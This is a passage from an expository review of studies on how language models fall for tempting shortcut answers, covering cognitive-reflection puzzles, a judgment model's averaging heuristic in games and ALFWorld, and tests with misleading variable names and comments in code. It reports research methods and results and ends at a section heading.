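When Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it, it still got 88% right. It must have computed those answers somehow or recognised the type of puzzle, and a model that can compute without writing can presumably also miscompute without writing. They therefore go too far in arguing that the older models' intuitive answers can only have come from something like quick intuition because a model that replies in a few words has nowhere to work through the steps. The kind of error did change, though. ChatGPT-4 made no intuitive errors when it wrote out its working, but when it didn't, 10% of its answers were intuitive and only about 2% were atypical.

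Changing the wording of the puzzles gives more direct evidence. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, ran an alternative version of the study, in which davinci-003 gave intuitive answers to 87% of the puzzles rather than 80%. The model got every bat-and-ball puzzle right when they took out "more than", and 98% of the lily pad puzzles right when they took out "doubles". But these changes turn the puzzles into aligned items. If the bat simply costs $1.00, subtraction gives the right price for the ball, so a model that always subtracts will succeed, and so will a model that can manage one step of arithmetic but not two.

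The change to the machine puzzles is more informative. Hagendorff and Fabi altered one number so that the series no longer had a pattern to complete, and the model got 86% right. The altered puzzles are close to neutral items, because the change removes the cue without making the lure correct. Evidently the model could solve most puzzles of this kind, and the pattern had been leading it to wrong answers.

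Instructions to reason gave mixed results. When Hagendorff and colleagues added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", davinci-003's intuitive but wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%. Correct answers rose from 5% to 28%, but atypical errors rose more, from 15% to 43%. The model had been using a shortcut, and this had hidden how bad it was at algebra. The choice of instruction also matters, since Hagendorff and Fabi found that the same model still gave the intuitive answer 71% of the time when told "Let's think step by step".

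Solved examples in the prompt helped much more. Two examples raised davinci-003's accuracy on machine puzzles from 2% to 92%, and seven raised its accuracy on lily pad puzzles from 12% to 92%. However, a model can solve every machine puzzle by repeating the duration in the question, and every lily pad puzzle by subtracting one from the total. The examples may only have replaced a shortcut that gives wrong answers with one that gives right answers, as extra training did for BERT on some of the HANS templates.

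#### Checking what the model knows

Hagendorff and colleagues also used 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. The intuitive response is to answer the question as asked. But a model that has wrongly learned that whales have gills would answer the same way, so after each intuitive answer the researchers started afresh and asked about the fact itself ("Do whales have gills?"). If the model got this wrong, they moved its original answer to the atypical category.

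Davinci-003 gave intuitive answers to 72% of these questions even after this check, compared with 64% for people, while ChatGPT-4 spotted the false assumption in 88%. Davinci-003's errors therefore aren't explained by a lack of knowledge, but they may reflect politeness. As Hagendorff and colleagues point out, people often overlook small slips to keep a conversation going, and a model trained on human text could do the same. Testing separately for the required knowledge is still useful, and it is central to the Jev experiments below.

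### Models playing human characters

Some researchers now use language models as stand-ins for people in surveys and experiments, but a model that never falls for a trick question is a poor substitute for a person. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, tested whether models make human-like errors when they play human characters. They gave 473 adults and several models two reflection tests of four questions each. One, an established test called CRT2, includes a question about how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. The tempting answer is 27 cubic feet, and the right answer is none. The researchers assembled the other test themselves.

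On the new test, people gave the right answer 36.1% of the time, the lure 41.1% and another wrong answer 22.8%. Many participants had already seen the CRT2 questions, so the researchers estimated their results without that exposure as 60.3% correct, 33.3% lures and 6.4% other errors. A lure isn't always the most common mistake, even when it is designed to be. On one question in the new test, 14.2% of people chose the lure and 25.5% gave some other wrong answer.

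In the main runs, each model played 471 characters. The prompts specified each character's age, personality and other details, along with a level of cognitive reflection from 0 to 4. The table compares how often people and models gave the tempting wrong answer.

| | CRT2 | New test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.3% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.3% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 10.3% | 13.1% |
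| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every question correctly, whatever character it was playing. Claude Sonnet 5 matched the human lure rate on CRT2 but made other errors less often than people did. Its average score implies that about 66% of its answers were correct and only about 1% were errors other than the lure. About 97% of its errors were therefore lures, compared with 84% of people's.

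If a model were answering for itself, 97% would be very strong evidence of a shortcut. Here the model was playing a character, so it may have worked out both the right answer and what an unreflective person would say, then given the unreflective answer. Several results suggest this. Lure rates fell steeply as the assigned level of reflection rose. Scores on the two tests correlated only modestly in people (0.36) but at 0.88 to 0.97 in the three models that made errors, as if each character had been set to pass or fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave lures only when the prompt told it that tempting wrong answers were correct role performance, and then in 10.2% of its answers.

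Perhaps the most telling evidence comes from turning off extended thinking, which cut Claude Sonnet 5's lure rate from 17.3% to 2.3% and DeepSeek V4-Pro's from 12.7% to 1.1% in a smaller set of runs with 150 characters. If the lures came from hasty answers, less thinking should have produced more of them, as it did when Hagendorff and colleagues stopped ChatGPT-4 from explaining itself. The models seem to need some thinking to play a careless person convincingly.

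Weatherhead and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 gave the tempting wrong answer 36.2% of the time in the smaller runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave it once in 2,400 answers. These figures may reflect how willingly each model plays a character more than how well it reasons. The researchers did not run the models without characters, which would have been the natural comparison.

### Jev and the shortcut defined in advance

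Jev, the judgment model from the company TypeSafe AI, wasn't playing a character in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. It writes no text, so testers can't check its reasoning for mistakes and have to rely on its choices. It is capable for its type. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran it on 37 public datasets, and it scored higher than Qwen3.8-27B, an openly downloadable language model, on 27 of them.

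Jev's near-perfect score on the CRT puzzles of Hagendorff and colleagues is not directly comparable with the 38% that people scored, because Jev had four options. It could check each one against the question and rule out wrong answers, such as 10 cents for the ball. Having options doesn't guarantee a high score, though, since davinci-003 got only 11.7% right when Hagendorff and Fabi turned the puzzles into multiple-choice questions.

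All of Jev's errors on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) were the tempting wrong answer, but Jev made errors on only 1% of the puzzles. The share of errors that match the tempting answer therefore means little without the error rate.

Yang and colleagues explain Jev's success by distinguishing *evaluation* from *simulation*. A decision needs only evaluation if the input contains enough information to judge which option is right. It needs simulation if it depends on a prediction that the input doesn't contain, such as what an opponent will do. They expected Jev to be good at evaluation and bad at simulation, and to fall back on a shortcut when it failed.

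They defined the shortcut for each task in advance. Otherwise, a tester could look through a model's errors, find a rule that fits most of them and call it the shortcut, because almost any set of errors will fit some rule. In ALFWorld, a household text game, the shortcut was to pick commands that mention something named in the task. They chose this rule after looking at one set of games, then tested it on another.

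### One game solved by hand

The other main test used 210 games in which two players each choose one of three actions at the same time. A table shows each player's payoff for every combination of actions, drawn at random from 0 to 99. Jev's instructions described the opponent as rational and fully informed. The shortcut was to choose the action with the highest average payoff.

Here are two of Jev's three actions in one of the games. In each cell, the first number is Jev's payoff and the second is the opponent's.

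| | Opponent plays L | Opponent plays M | Opponent plays R | Jev's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev plays B | 54, 21 | 2, 9 | 83, 34 | 46.3 |
| Jev plays C | 86, 56 | 85, 0 | 62, 99 | 77.7 |

R is the opponent's best action whatever Jev plays. For example, it gives the opponent 34 rather than 21 or 9 if Jev plays B, and 99 rather than 56 or 0 if Jev plays C. A rational opponent will therefore play R, in which case Jev gets 83 from B, 62 from C and 12 from A, so the right answer is B. The tempting wrong answer is C, which has the highest average payoff for Jev. Jev gave C a probability of 0.79 and B only 0.13.

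In 90 of the games, like this one, the shortcut gives the wrong action. Yang and colleagues call these games misleading. In another 90, the aligned items, the shortcut gives the right action. In the remaining 30, one of Jev's actions has a higher payoff than the others whatever the opponent does.

Jev got all 30 of these last games right. The shortcut would too, because an action with a higher payoff in every column must also have the highest average. These games are therefore additional aligned items, and they can't show that Jev was doing anything better than averaging, although Yang and colleagues count the result as successful evaluation.

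In the other aligned games, accuracy ranged from 77% to 93%, depending on how many steps of reasoning about the opponent the game required. In the misleading games it was 33%, the same as random choice, but the errors were not random.

| Misleading games | Correct | Lure | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 33% | 60% | 7% |
| Random choice | 33% | 33% | 33% |

As noted earlier, 90% of the errors fell on the lure, compared with the half expected from an even spread. The number of reasoning steps made no detectable difference once Yang and colleagues had controlled for whether the shortcut worked. A wider gap between the best average and the next best made Jev more accurate in aligned games and less accurate in misleading ones, which is hard to explain unless Jev was using the shortcut.

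Averaging was not the only possible rule, though. A cautious player who looks only at the worst outcome of each action would also choose C in the example, since C never pays less than 62, while B can pay 2 and A can pay 12 or less. To compare such rules, Yang and colleagues fitted Jev's probabilities with the formula

P(a) ∝ exp(λ × v(a))

where v(a) is the value a rule gives to action a, and λ sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice. The average-payoff rule fitted best and predicted 77% of Jev's choices. Rules based on the best or the worst outcome each predicted 66%. With the fitted λ of 0.055 per payoff point, the average-payoff rule says that C should be exp(0.055 × 31.4) = 5.6 times as likely as B in the example. Jev's probabilities put it at 0.79/0.13, or about 6 times.

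### Errors in the household game

ALFWorld is a less artificial test. Yang and colleagues replayed games that a hand-coded expert had won and asked Jev to choose the next command at each step. In the clean-knife task, Jev assigned a probability of 0.60 to going to the drawer while the knife was still dirty. That command became correct once the knife was clean, and Jev chose it then.

At 70 steps in the test, the needed command mentioned nothing named in the task, but at least one wrong command, called a lure, did. Jev chose an acceptable command at 36% of these steps and a lure at 56%. Lures made up 89% of its errors. There were often dozens of commands to choose from, and if Jev's errors had been spread evenly over the wrong ones, only about one in eight would have been a lure.

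This effect looks much bigger than the 90% against one half in matrix games, partly because many of the wrong commands in an ALFWorld kitchen are things no sensible player would try, whereas both wrong actions in a matrix game are plausible. A player who understood the task and occasionally slipped would probably still go somewhere relevant to it, and so would hit a lure more than one time in eight. Jev's 99% accuracy on comparable aligned steps is better evidence, because it shows that Jev could handle this sort of decision when the shortcut worked.

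### Supplying the missing prediction

A high share of errors on the lure shows that something draws the model there, but not why the model fails to do better. Jev might be unable to predict what the opponent will do, or unable to choose well once it has the prediction. Or it might be able to do both, but not in the same call. To separate these possibilities, Yang and colleagues asked Jev for the prediction in a separate call. They also tested adding a prediction to the input before asking for a decision. In ALFWorld, the prediction is what has to happen next, such as cleaning the knife. The table shows how often Jev was right on conflict items only.

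| | Prediction asked separately | Decision, nothing supplied | Decision, correct prediction supplied | Decision, Jev's own prediction supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | 90% | 33% | 98% | 94% |
| ALFWorld, "clean some butterknife and put it in drawer" | 100% | 68% | 86% | 86% |
| ALFWorld, "put a clean butterknife in drawer" | 33% | 6% | 92% | 33% |

The 98% alone is weak evidence that Jev relies on a shortcut. Once Jev is told that the opponent will play R, it only has to find the largest of three numbers, so a model too weak for two-step problems would improve in the same way. Averaging is also reasonable for a player who has no idea what the opponent will do, since it is the best policy if all three actions are equally likely.

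Jev could usually predict the opponent's action, naming it correctly 90% of the time when asked separately. Yet its choices in the original games were no better when it could make the right prediction (32% correct) than when it couldn't (35%). When Yang and colleagues copied Jev's own prediction into the input, adding no outside information, accuracy rose to 94%. Even when the copied prediction was wrong, Jev chose the best reply to it in 24 of 26 calls, so it was using the prediction and not just benefiting from a longer prompt. Telling Jev to reason about the opponent first, without supplying a prediction, didn't help.

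Jev's predictions were less impressive than the 90% suggests. In 88% of calls, it named the action with the highest average payoff *for the opponent*, which is the same shortcut applied to the opponent's choice. This usually works, but in the 17 misleading games where it doesn't, Jev was right only 55% of the time. It also identified actions that a rational opponent would never play in only 19% of cases. With two calls in a row, Jev therefore averages the opponent's payoffs and then picks the best reply, which is one more step of reasoning than in a single call but not a full analysis of the game.

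In ALFWorld, the cause of the errors depended on the wording of the task. When the task listed the steps in order, Jev always answered that cleaning came next when asked directly, but it didn't always act on that answer, much as in the games. When the task mentioned only a clean butterknife, Jev usually got the next step wrong even when asked, and every wrong answer was to put the object in place. Copying that answer into the input did little good. Both wordings led to the same kind of tempting wrong answer, but the errors would need different fixes. A second call is enough for the first wording, while for the second the missing step has to come from a source other than Jev.

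The wording results also suggest a second shortcut. Jev seems to follow the order in which the task mentions the actions. When Yang and colleagues changed only the wording, accuracy rose from 6% to 73% in one direction and fell from 66% to 11% in the other. Accuracy was 24% with "put some butterknife in drawer after cleaning it", which mentions the steps in the wrong order but says clearly which comes first. All these tasks name the drawer, so a model that only looked for named objects and places should do about equally badly on each version. The shortcut defined in advance would not have revealed this second one.

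Yang and colleagues also had a program try every available command in a copy of the game and add the results to Jev's options. For example, the option to go to the sink now included the information that this would make it possible to clean the knife. At the misleading steps, accuracy rose from 36% to 79%, and lure choices fell from 56% to 21%. Jev won 116 of 134 complete games with this help and 42 without it.

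The extra text might have helped only by adding words from the task to the right option, which Jev could then have picked by matching words. To check, the researchers gave the same text to a simple program that picks the option sharing the most words with the task. The program won 18 games and Jev won 116, so word matching can't explain Jev's score.

Yang and colleagues tested only Jev and say they can't tell whether other models that answer without written reasoning have the same weakness. The benchmark by Deußer and colleagues partly answers this. With thinking switched off, Qwen3.8-27B completed 54.5% of ALFWorld's unseen tasks, compared with 35% for Jev in the same test. But it shared Jev's failures on FrozenLake, a game where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. Jev almost never moved away from the goal to get round a hole, which seems much like carrying a dirty knife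 straight to the drawer.

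## Programs whose names and comments misdescribe them

In Jev's games, the right move depended on a prediction that was not in the input. A short computer program contains everything needed to work out its result. It usually also contains a cue, because programmers tend to name functions after what they do. In *output prediction*, a model reads a program and an input and must give the output without running the program. The tester can run the program to find the right answer.

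Here is a function in the programming language Python whose name does not fit its code.

```python
def largest(numbers):
    result = 0
    for n in numbers:
        result = result + n
    return result
```

Suppose a function's name suggests that it finds the largest number in a list, but its code adds the numbers, so it returns 10 for the list [2, 5, 3]. A model that relies on the name will answer 5, which is the lure. A model that follows the loop but misses the last number will answer 7, which counts as an other error. Renaming the function `add_up` makes the item aligned, and renaming it `f` makes it neutral. For the list [5, 0], the sum and the largest number are both 5, so the item can't distinguish a model that relies on the name from one that reads the code.

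Renaming a variable doesn't change what the function does, as long as the replacement is consistent and the new name isn't already in use. Python uses a name like `result` only to find a stored value. If a programmer replaces `result` with `banana` everywhere, each line still reads and updates the same value, and the function still returns 10. But if someone renamed `n` to `result`, each pass through the loop would overwrite the running total, and the function would return 6. A few programs depend on particular names, for instance when they look up a variable by a piece of text, and testers have to leave those names unchanged. Python ignores comments, so changing them doesn't affect what the function does.

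### CodeCrash

Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, tested 17 models on 1,279 questions about programs with altered code, names or comments. 800 questions came from CRUXEval, a collection of short programs written by a language model, with functions called `f`. The other 479 came from LiveCodeBench and use solutions that people submitted to the programming site LeetCode. The function names in these solutions are usually meaningful. Lam and colleagues ran each altered program to make sure it still worked. The last column of the table gives the most obvious way each alteration could cause errors.

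| Alteration | What changes | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Placeholders such as `Var_1` replace the names | Removes a cue |
| Reformatting | Conditions take a roundabout but equivalent form | Adds difficulty |
| Garbage code | Useless lines appear among the real ones | Adds difficulty |
| Misleading comments | Comments contradict the code | Adds a false cue |
| Misleading print statements | The program prints similar false messages | Adds a false cue |
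| Misleading hints | A comment makes a plausible but wrong claim about the result | Adds a false cue |

Relative to their accuracy on the unaltered programs, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 23.2% when they answered directly and 13.8% when they reasoned step by step. A model that scored 60% on the unaltered programs would drop to about 46% with the first loss and 52% with the second. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which are now far behind the best models.

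Models trained to reason at length before answering were more robust, but they wrote two to three times as much when the comments contradicted the code. Lam and colleagues describe a case in which one such model, QwQ-32B, worked out the right answer, −1, and then noticed a comment that gave the answer as 12. It tried to prove that 12 was right, could not reconcile this with its own working, and got stuck. The false comment clearly caused that failure, but most of the errors counted in the averages are harder to explain.

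A model may do worse on an altered program because it relied on a helpful name that is now gone, because the program is harder to follow, as it would be for a person if someone scattered useless lines through it, or because it believed a false comment. The overall averages combine these causes, and even a single alteration can involve more than one. A false comment, for instance, gives the model more to read as well as a wrong idea of the code. If a hint states a particular wrong value, a scorer could count how many wrong answers repeat it, but that count can't be recovered from the loss of accuracy alone.

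In an earlier draft of the study, Lam and colleagues found that placeholders did more harm on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval, where the functions already had uninformative names. If placeholders were simply hard to read, they should have done similar harm on both. The difference is some evidence that models had been using the descriptive names, but LiveCodeBench programs are also more complicated, which might make any change to them more harmful.

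### Removing a cue and reversing it

A better way to separate the causes is to test the same program with descriptive names (the aligned version), placeholder names (neutral) and misleading names (conflict). Suppose two models have the following accuracy.

| | Descriptive names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Model D | 90% | 90% | 70% |

Both models lose 20 points between descriptive and misleading names. Model C loses them all when the names disappear, and false names do it no further harm. It had been using good names as an aid, and it apparently disregards bad ones. Model D reads the code perfectly well without helpful names but goes wrong when the names suggest something else. The total loss is the sum of two parts:

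total loss = (descriptive − placeholders) + (placeholders − misleading)

The first bracket is the drop in performance from removing the cue, and the second is the further drop from reversing it. The first may also include some added difficulty, because placeholders can be hard to keep apart. The second may include the effect of distraction, because false names can distract a model without leading it to any particular answer. To show that a model is following the false names, a tester also has to look at which wrong answers it gives.

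Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a testing framework called Face/Off that replaces a program's names with either placeholders or misleading names. The placeholders are labels such as `func0` and `var0`. The misleading names come from a second, randomly chosen program. Function names replace function names, variable names replace variable names, and so on, in order of appearance. For example, one program that measures how far numbers lie from their average was given names from a program that counts even and odd digits, so the line that computes the average became `even_count = sum(num) / len(num)`.

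If all of a program's names come from one donor program, a model that relies on names should describe the donor instead of the program it was given. Most of the tests therefore required models to describe what a program does rather than predict what it returns. These tests used 600 samples from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions and their descriptions.

In the simplest test, the model had to decide whether a description matched a program. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 88.3% with the original names to 79.7% with placeholders and 67.9% with donor names. Almost all the extra errors were rejections of correct descriptions. The model accepted 76.5% of these descriptions with the original names and only 39.2% with donor names. It could have rejected them because the donor names didn't fit the description, even if it couldn't work out what the code does, so the errors don't show that it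 mistook the program for the donor.

#### Choosing between two descriptions

Shen and colleagues then showed the models a description of the actual program and one of the donor, and asked which fitted the code. The last column of the table is s, an estimate of the share of programs on which the donor names triggered the wrong choice, with placeholders as the neutral condition.

| | Original names | Placeholders | Donor names | s |
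|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% | 23% |

Three of the models are almost exactly like model D. GPT-4o-mini scored the same with placeholders as with the original names, so it did not need helpful names for this task. Its errors rose from about 1% to 24% only when the names came from another program. GPT-3.5-turbo lost accuracy with placeholders and again with names from another program, which suggests that it relied on the original names and also followed the false ones.

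However, the test has only two options, so every error is a choice of the lure, as on HANS. If the donor names merely confused a model, it might guess and pick the donor's description half the time. GPT-4o-mini's 76.11% could come from following the names on 23% of the programs or from guessing on 47% of them. Guessing is the less believable explanation, because GPT-4o-mini would have to be confused by nearly half the programs that it could match almost perfectly when the names meant nothing. Guessing is harder to dismiss for GPT-3.5-turbo, whose score was close to chance. Adding an unrelated program's description as a third option would help separate the two explanations, since a model that was guessing would choose it about as often as the donor's. Four-way scoring of outputs and activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another, can provide further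 evidence.

#### Where the summaries drift

In the summary test, the models wrote a one-sentence summary of each program with donor names. Shen and colleagues measured how closely its wording resembled the program's own description, the donor's description and, as a control, the description of an unrelated program. The summaries were closest to the program's own description, but they resembled the donor's more than the unrelated one. The pattern was the same when the researchers compared them with the models' own summaries of the programs instead. Confusion alone would not make a summary resemble the donor's description more than an unrelated one, so the names influenced what the models wrote.

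It is harder to say how much the models misunderstood. A summary that borrows the words "even" and "count" from the code will resemble the donor's description even if the rest of it is accurate. Scores based on shared wording can also be high when a model has little chance of understanding the program. GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries scored 18.75 on one such measure, ROUGE-L, with the original code and 14.97 when placeholders replaced the descriptive names. Shen and colleagues also kept the original names but shuffled all the code's symbols and words, so that the program no longer did anything. Its vocabulary was still enough for a score of 15.04, about the same as for intact code with placeholders.

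The summary and choice tests also differ in which change did more harm. GPT-4o-mini's ROUGE-L score for summaries fell from 17.8 to 14.4 when placeholders replaced the names, and only slightly further, to 13.7, when donor names did. Placeholders had not hurt its performance in the choice test. This makes sense if the names mainly supply vocabulary, because a model has to find its own words to write a summary but is given them when it chooses between descriptions.

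When only one name was replaced, changing the function's name lowered summary scores the most. The average score was 16.8 after that change, 18.5 after a change to the name of one of the function's inputs, and 19.0 after a change to the name of another variable. The model used for this comparison isn't identified as GPT-3.5-turbo. The function's name usually appears only once, so the number of times the false word appears does not fully explain the ranking.

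#### Finishing a program

In another test, the models had to complete a partly written function. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 succeeded on 86.2% of the problems with the original names and 89.4% with placeholders, so removing the names did no harm. With donor names, which reversed the originals, it succeeded on 57.5%, about 32 points lower than with placeholders.

One of GPT-3.5-turbo's failures shows what following a name can look like. The model completed the program that measures distance from the average correctly when it had its original names or placeholders. When the names came from the donor program that counts even and odd digits, the model wrote code that returned the difference between the counts of even and odd numbers in the list, although the line before had computed an average. An ordinary slip in calculating the distance from the average is unlikely to produce that code. But this is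 a single example, and Shen and colleagues chose it from cases where renaming had turned a success into a failure.

Calling this an error is also more debatable than in output prediction. The models did not receive the written description of the problem, so the names were part of the evidence about what the programmer wanted. A human programmer who found a function called `even_odd_count` with a strange first line might conclude that the line was the mistake. Names are also evidence of purpose, to some extent, when a model describes or summarizes code. Code that multiplies two numbers could compute the area of a room or the price of an order, and a reader could tell which only from the names.

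#### Warning the model

Shen and colleagues tried warning the models in the summary test, either by giving them solved examples with altered names or by telling them that names might be false and asking them to replace the names with placeholders before answering. The warnings raised several scores with donor names, but every model still scored lower than it did with the original names.

They also trained smaller models on code with placeholders. For CodeT5, this raised the score for summaries of programs with donor names from 11.7 to 15.0, but lowered the score with original names from 22.6 to 20.9. Training on a mixture of ordinary and placeholder code preserved the score with original names, but raised the score with donor names only to 12.3. Teaching a model to rely less on names thus lowered its score when the names were good, as expected if names are often useful.

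### Controls for difficulty and need

Two further experiments help show what the renaming results measure. In the first, Shen and colleagues inserted a useless block of code without changing any names. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy at matching descriptions fell from 78.3% to 64.0%, while the other three models each lost less than one percentage point. Added difficulty alone can therefore greatly reduce a weak model's accuracy, but it doesn't explain well why the other models had trouble with donor names.

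The useless block was a control for a test of *external* names, such as those of functions in a software library. The main experiments left these names unchanged, because changing them would normally break the program, so even the placeholder versions kept some revealing words. A program that calls a library function named `send_email` is easy to describe whatever its own variables are called. To hide such names, the researchers added a line that gives the library function a second, uninformative name, and used that name in the rest of the program. Models scored a further 2 to 4 points lower at matching descriptions on these programs than on placeholder programs with a useless block. The near-perfect placeholder scores in the choice test may therefore depend partly on external names, and not only on reading what the code does.

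In the second experiment, models had to choose a variable's *type* from 15 options. A type is the kind of value a variable holds, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list. For example, if a program sets a variable to an empty list and then adds items to it, the variable holds a list, even if its name is `is_ready`. The researchers selected 317 variables whose types were clear from the surrounding code and removed comments and labels that gave the type away. They then either kept the variable's name or replaced it with a placeholder or a real name that usually goes with a different type.

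| | Original name | Placeholder | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6% | 79.5% | 84.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.5% | 88.3% | 89.0% |

None of the differences from the original names was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The only significant difference was that GPT-4o-mini did 5.4 points better with misleading names than with placeholders, which is the opposite of the expected direction.

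GPT-4o-mini chose the donor's description for about a quarter of the programs, but in the type test, where a few lines of code settled the answer, a false name had little effect. Shen and colleagues describe the type test as a limit on their main finding, and accept that the larger effects elsewhere arose partly in tasks where names can legitimately help.

The boundary is not precise, though. The type test changed one name per item, while the main tests changed all the eligible names at once, including the function's own name, which had the most influence on summaries. Most of the types were also simple ones that the models could nearly always identify. Misleading names might do more damage if there were more of them or if the answer took ten steps to work out instead of one. Shen and colleagues scored only accuracy here, but they could also have counted how many errors matched the type the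 name suggested, since with 15 types few errors would match by chance.

### False names in output prediction

In output prediction, the programmer's intent doesn't matter, because names never affect the right answer. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested four models on this task with five sets of names: the originals, placeholders, long strings of look-alike characters, unrelated terms from fields such as medicine (`adrenaline`, for example), and misleading names such as `compute_max` for a function that adds. They kept only fairly complicated programs, 37 from the ClassEval collection and 96 from LiveCodeBench. The table gives the four models' average accuracy, calculated from their separate scores.

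| | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Placeholders | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Look-alike strings | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Unrelated terms | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading names | 81.1% | 87.2% |

Replacing the names with placeholders lowered accuracy, but using misleading names did not lower it further. On LiveCodeBench, the models did better with misleading names than with placeholders. GPT-4o scored 82.9% with the original names, 75.5% with placeholders and 82.3% with misleading names. Across the four models and two collections, accuracy was higher with misleading names than with placeholders in four comparisons and lower in the other four. These models look more like model C than model D.

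The look-alike strings did the most harm. They suggest nothing about what a program does but are hard to tell apart, so they clearly add difficulty without misdirection. Misleading names may have done relatively little damage because a word like `compute_max`, though it gives the wrong idea of a function, is easy to recognise when it comes up again, and because the models had instructions to work through the program step by step. Someone who compared only the original and look-alike versions would see a loss of 9 to 14 points and might wrongly conclude that the models had been judging programs by their names.

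With so few programs, differences of a few points mean little. One ClassEval program accounts for 2.7 points, although the researchers averaged five attempts at each. They also did not sort the wrong outputs by whether they matched what the false name suggested, so a few could have matched.

Le and colleagues did count another kind of lure, the published output of a program that the model may have seen in training. They suspected that familiar names help models recall such programs and their outputs, so they gave the programs new inputs that produce different outputs and counted how often a model still gave the old one. They left out questions with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, to reduce coincidental matches.

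On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and twice with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3, and DeepSeek V3 never gave the old output. On ClassEval, such answers were rare whichever names were used. The counts are small, but some of the accuracy GPT-4o lost when names were removed may have come from remembering outputs rather than reading the program, since a remembered output is correct on the original inputs. A score can also overstate a model's ability when a correct output hides mistakes in the intermediate steps.

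A later study of smaller models found the opposite pattern. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) used 20 short functions that 50 computer science students had attempted in an earlier experiment. The table gives results for the two most accurate models and the students.

| | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
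| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Students with most experience | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

Removing the names made almost no difference to either model, while reversing them lowered scores by 10 to 12 points. Both models behave like model D. The students' overall score fell little with either change, and the most experienced students had their best score with misleading names. The researchers suggest that experienced programmers rely on the code rather than the names. That would explain why false names didn't lower their score, but not why it rose. The rise may well be chance, since the group was small.

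The two studies of output prediction may disagree because they used different models, programs and prompts. Small models may be more easily misled, or the 20 functions may have had more misleading names. The models were tested on each function many times under varied prompts, but with only 20 functions, a few with especially misleading names could account for most of the loss in accuracy.

### Newer models

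Most of the evidence in this area comes from old models. Face/Off (Shen et al., September 2026) ran its main tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, all from 2024 or earlier. The results show that the method can detect misdirection, but they provide little evidence of how often a leading model would make the same mistakes now.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested some newer models on CRUXEval. They replaced every name with one drawn at random from large Python projects, favouring common names. The new names were therefore ordinary words unrelated to the program, rather than names chosen to suggest a wrong result. The last column of the table gives accuracy with the original names but a different prompt, which told the models to pay attention to types and to say if the program would stop with an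 error.

| | Original names | Random names | Original names, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% | 97.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected by the random names, and GPT-5 Nano lost about 3 points. GPT-5.2 lost more than 23 points, but the new prompt alone lowered its accuracy by the same amount, so the drop does not show heavy reliance on names. Its accuracy also fell to 76.4% when Spiess and colleagues rewrote the code in equivalent forms, and to 79.6% when they changed the inputs. CRUXEval's functions are called `f`, so the original names revealed little about them.

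GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have been sensitive to almost any change to the usual test. Familiarity with a public benchmark might explain part of this, but Spiess and colleagues did not establish the cause. They found that in about 4% of the cases GPT-5.2 had previously got right, the new prompt led it to predict errors that would not occur, which accounts for only some of the loss. Without a test that changed something other than the names, the fall from 99.2% to 75.8% would have been easy to mistake for reliance on a shortcut.

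In a small case study, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 two programs with false names. The code was sometimes readable and sometimes scrambled by software to make it hard to read. Claude corrected the false names whenever the code was readable. When it had to restore scrambled code, it usually kept them, often beside its own correct comments about what the code did. A scorer who looked only at the names would count these as cue-matching errors, but the comments suggest that Claude had not misunderstood the code. Keeping the names may even be right if the task is to recover the program as its author wrote it.

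None of these studies includes the leading models of late 2026, and no one seems to have published a comparison of descriptive, placeholder and misleading names on those models yet.

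## Tracing a misleading name or comment inside a model

Many tests of misleading names measure lost accuracy without checking whether the wrong answers match what the names suggest. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, checked this on short Python programs, then looked inside the models to find where a misleading word has its effect. Looking inside a model requires full access to it, so they used four small, openly downloadable models from 2024 or earlier: CodeLlama 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

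### One small edit at a time

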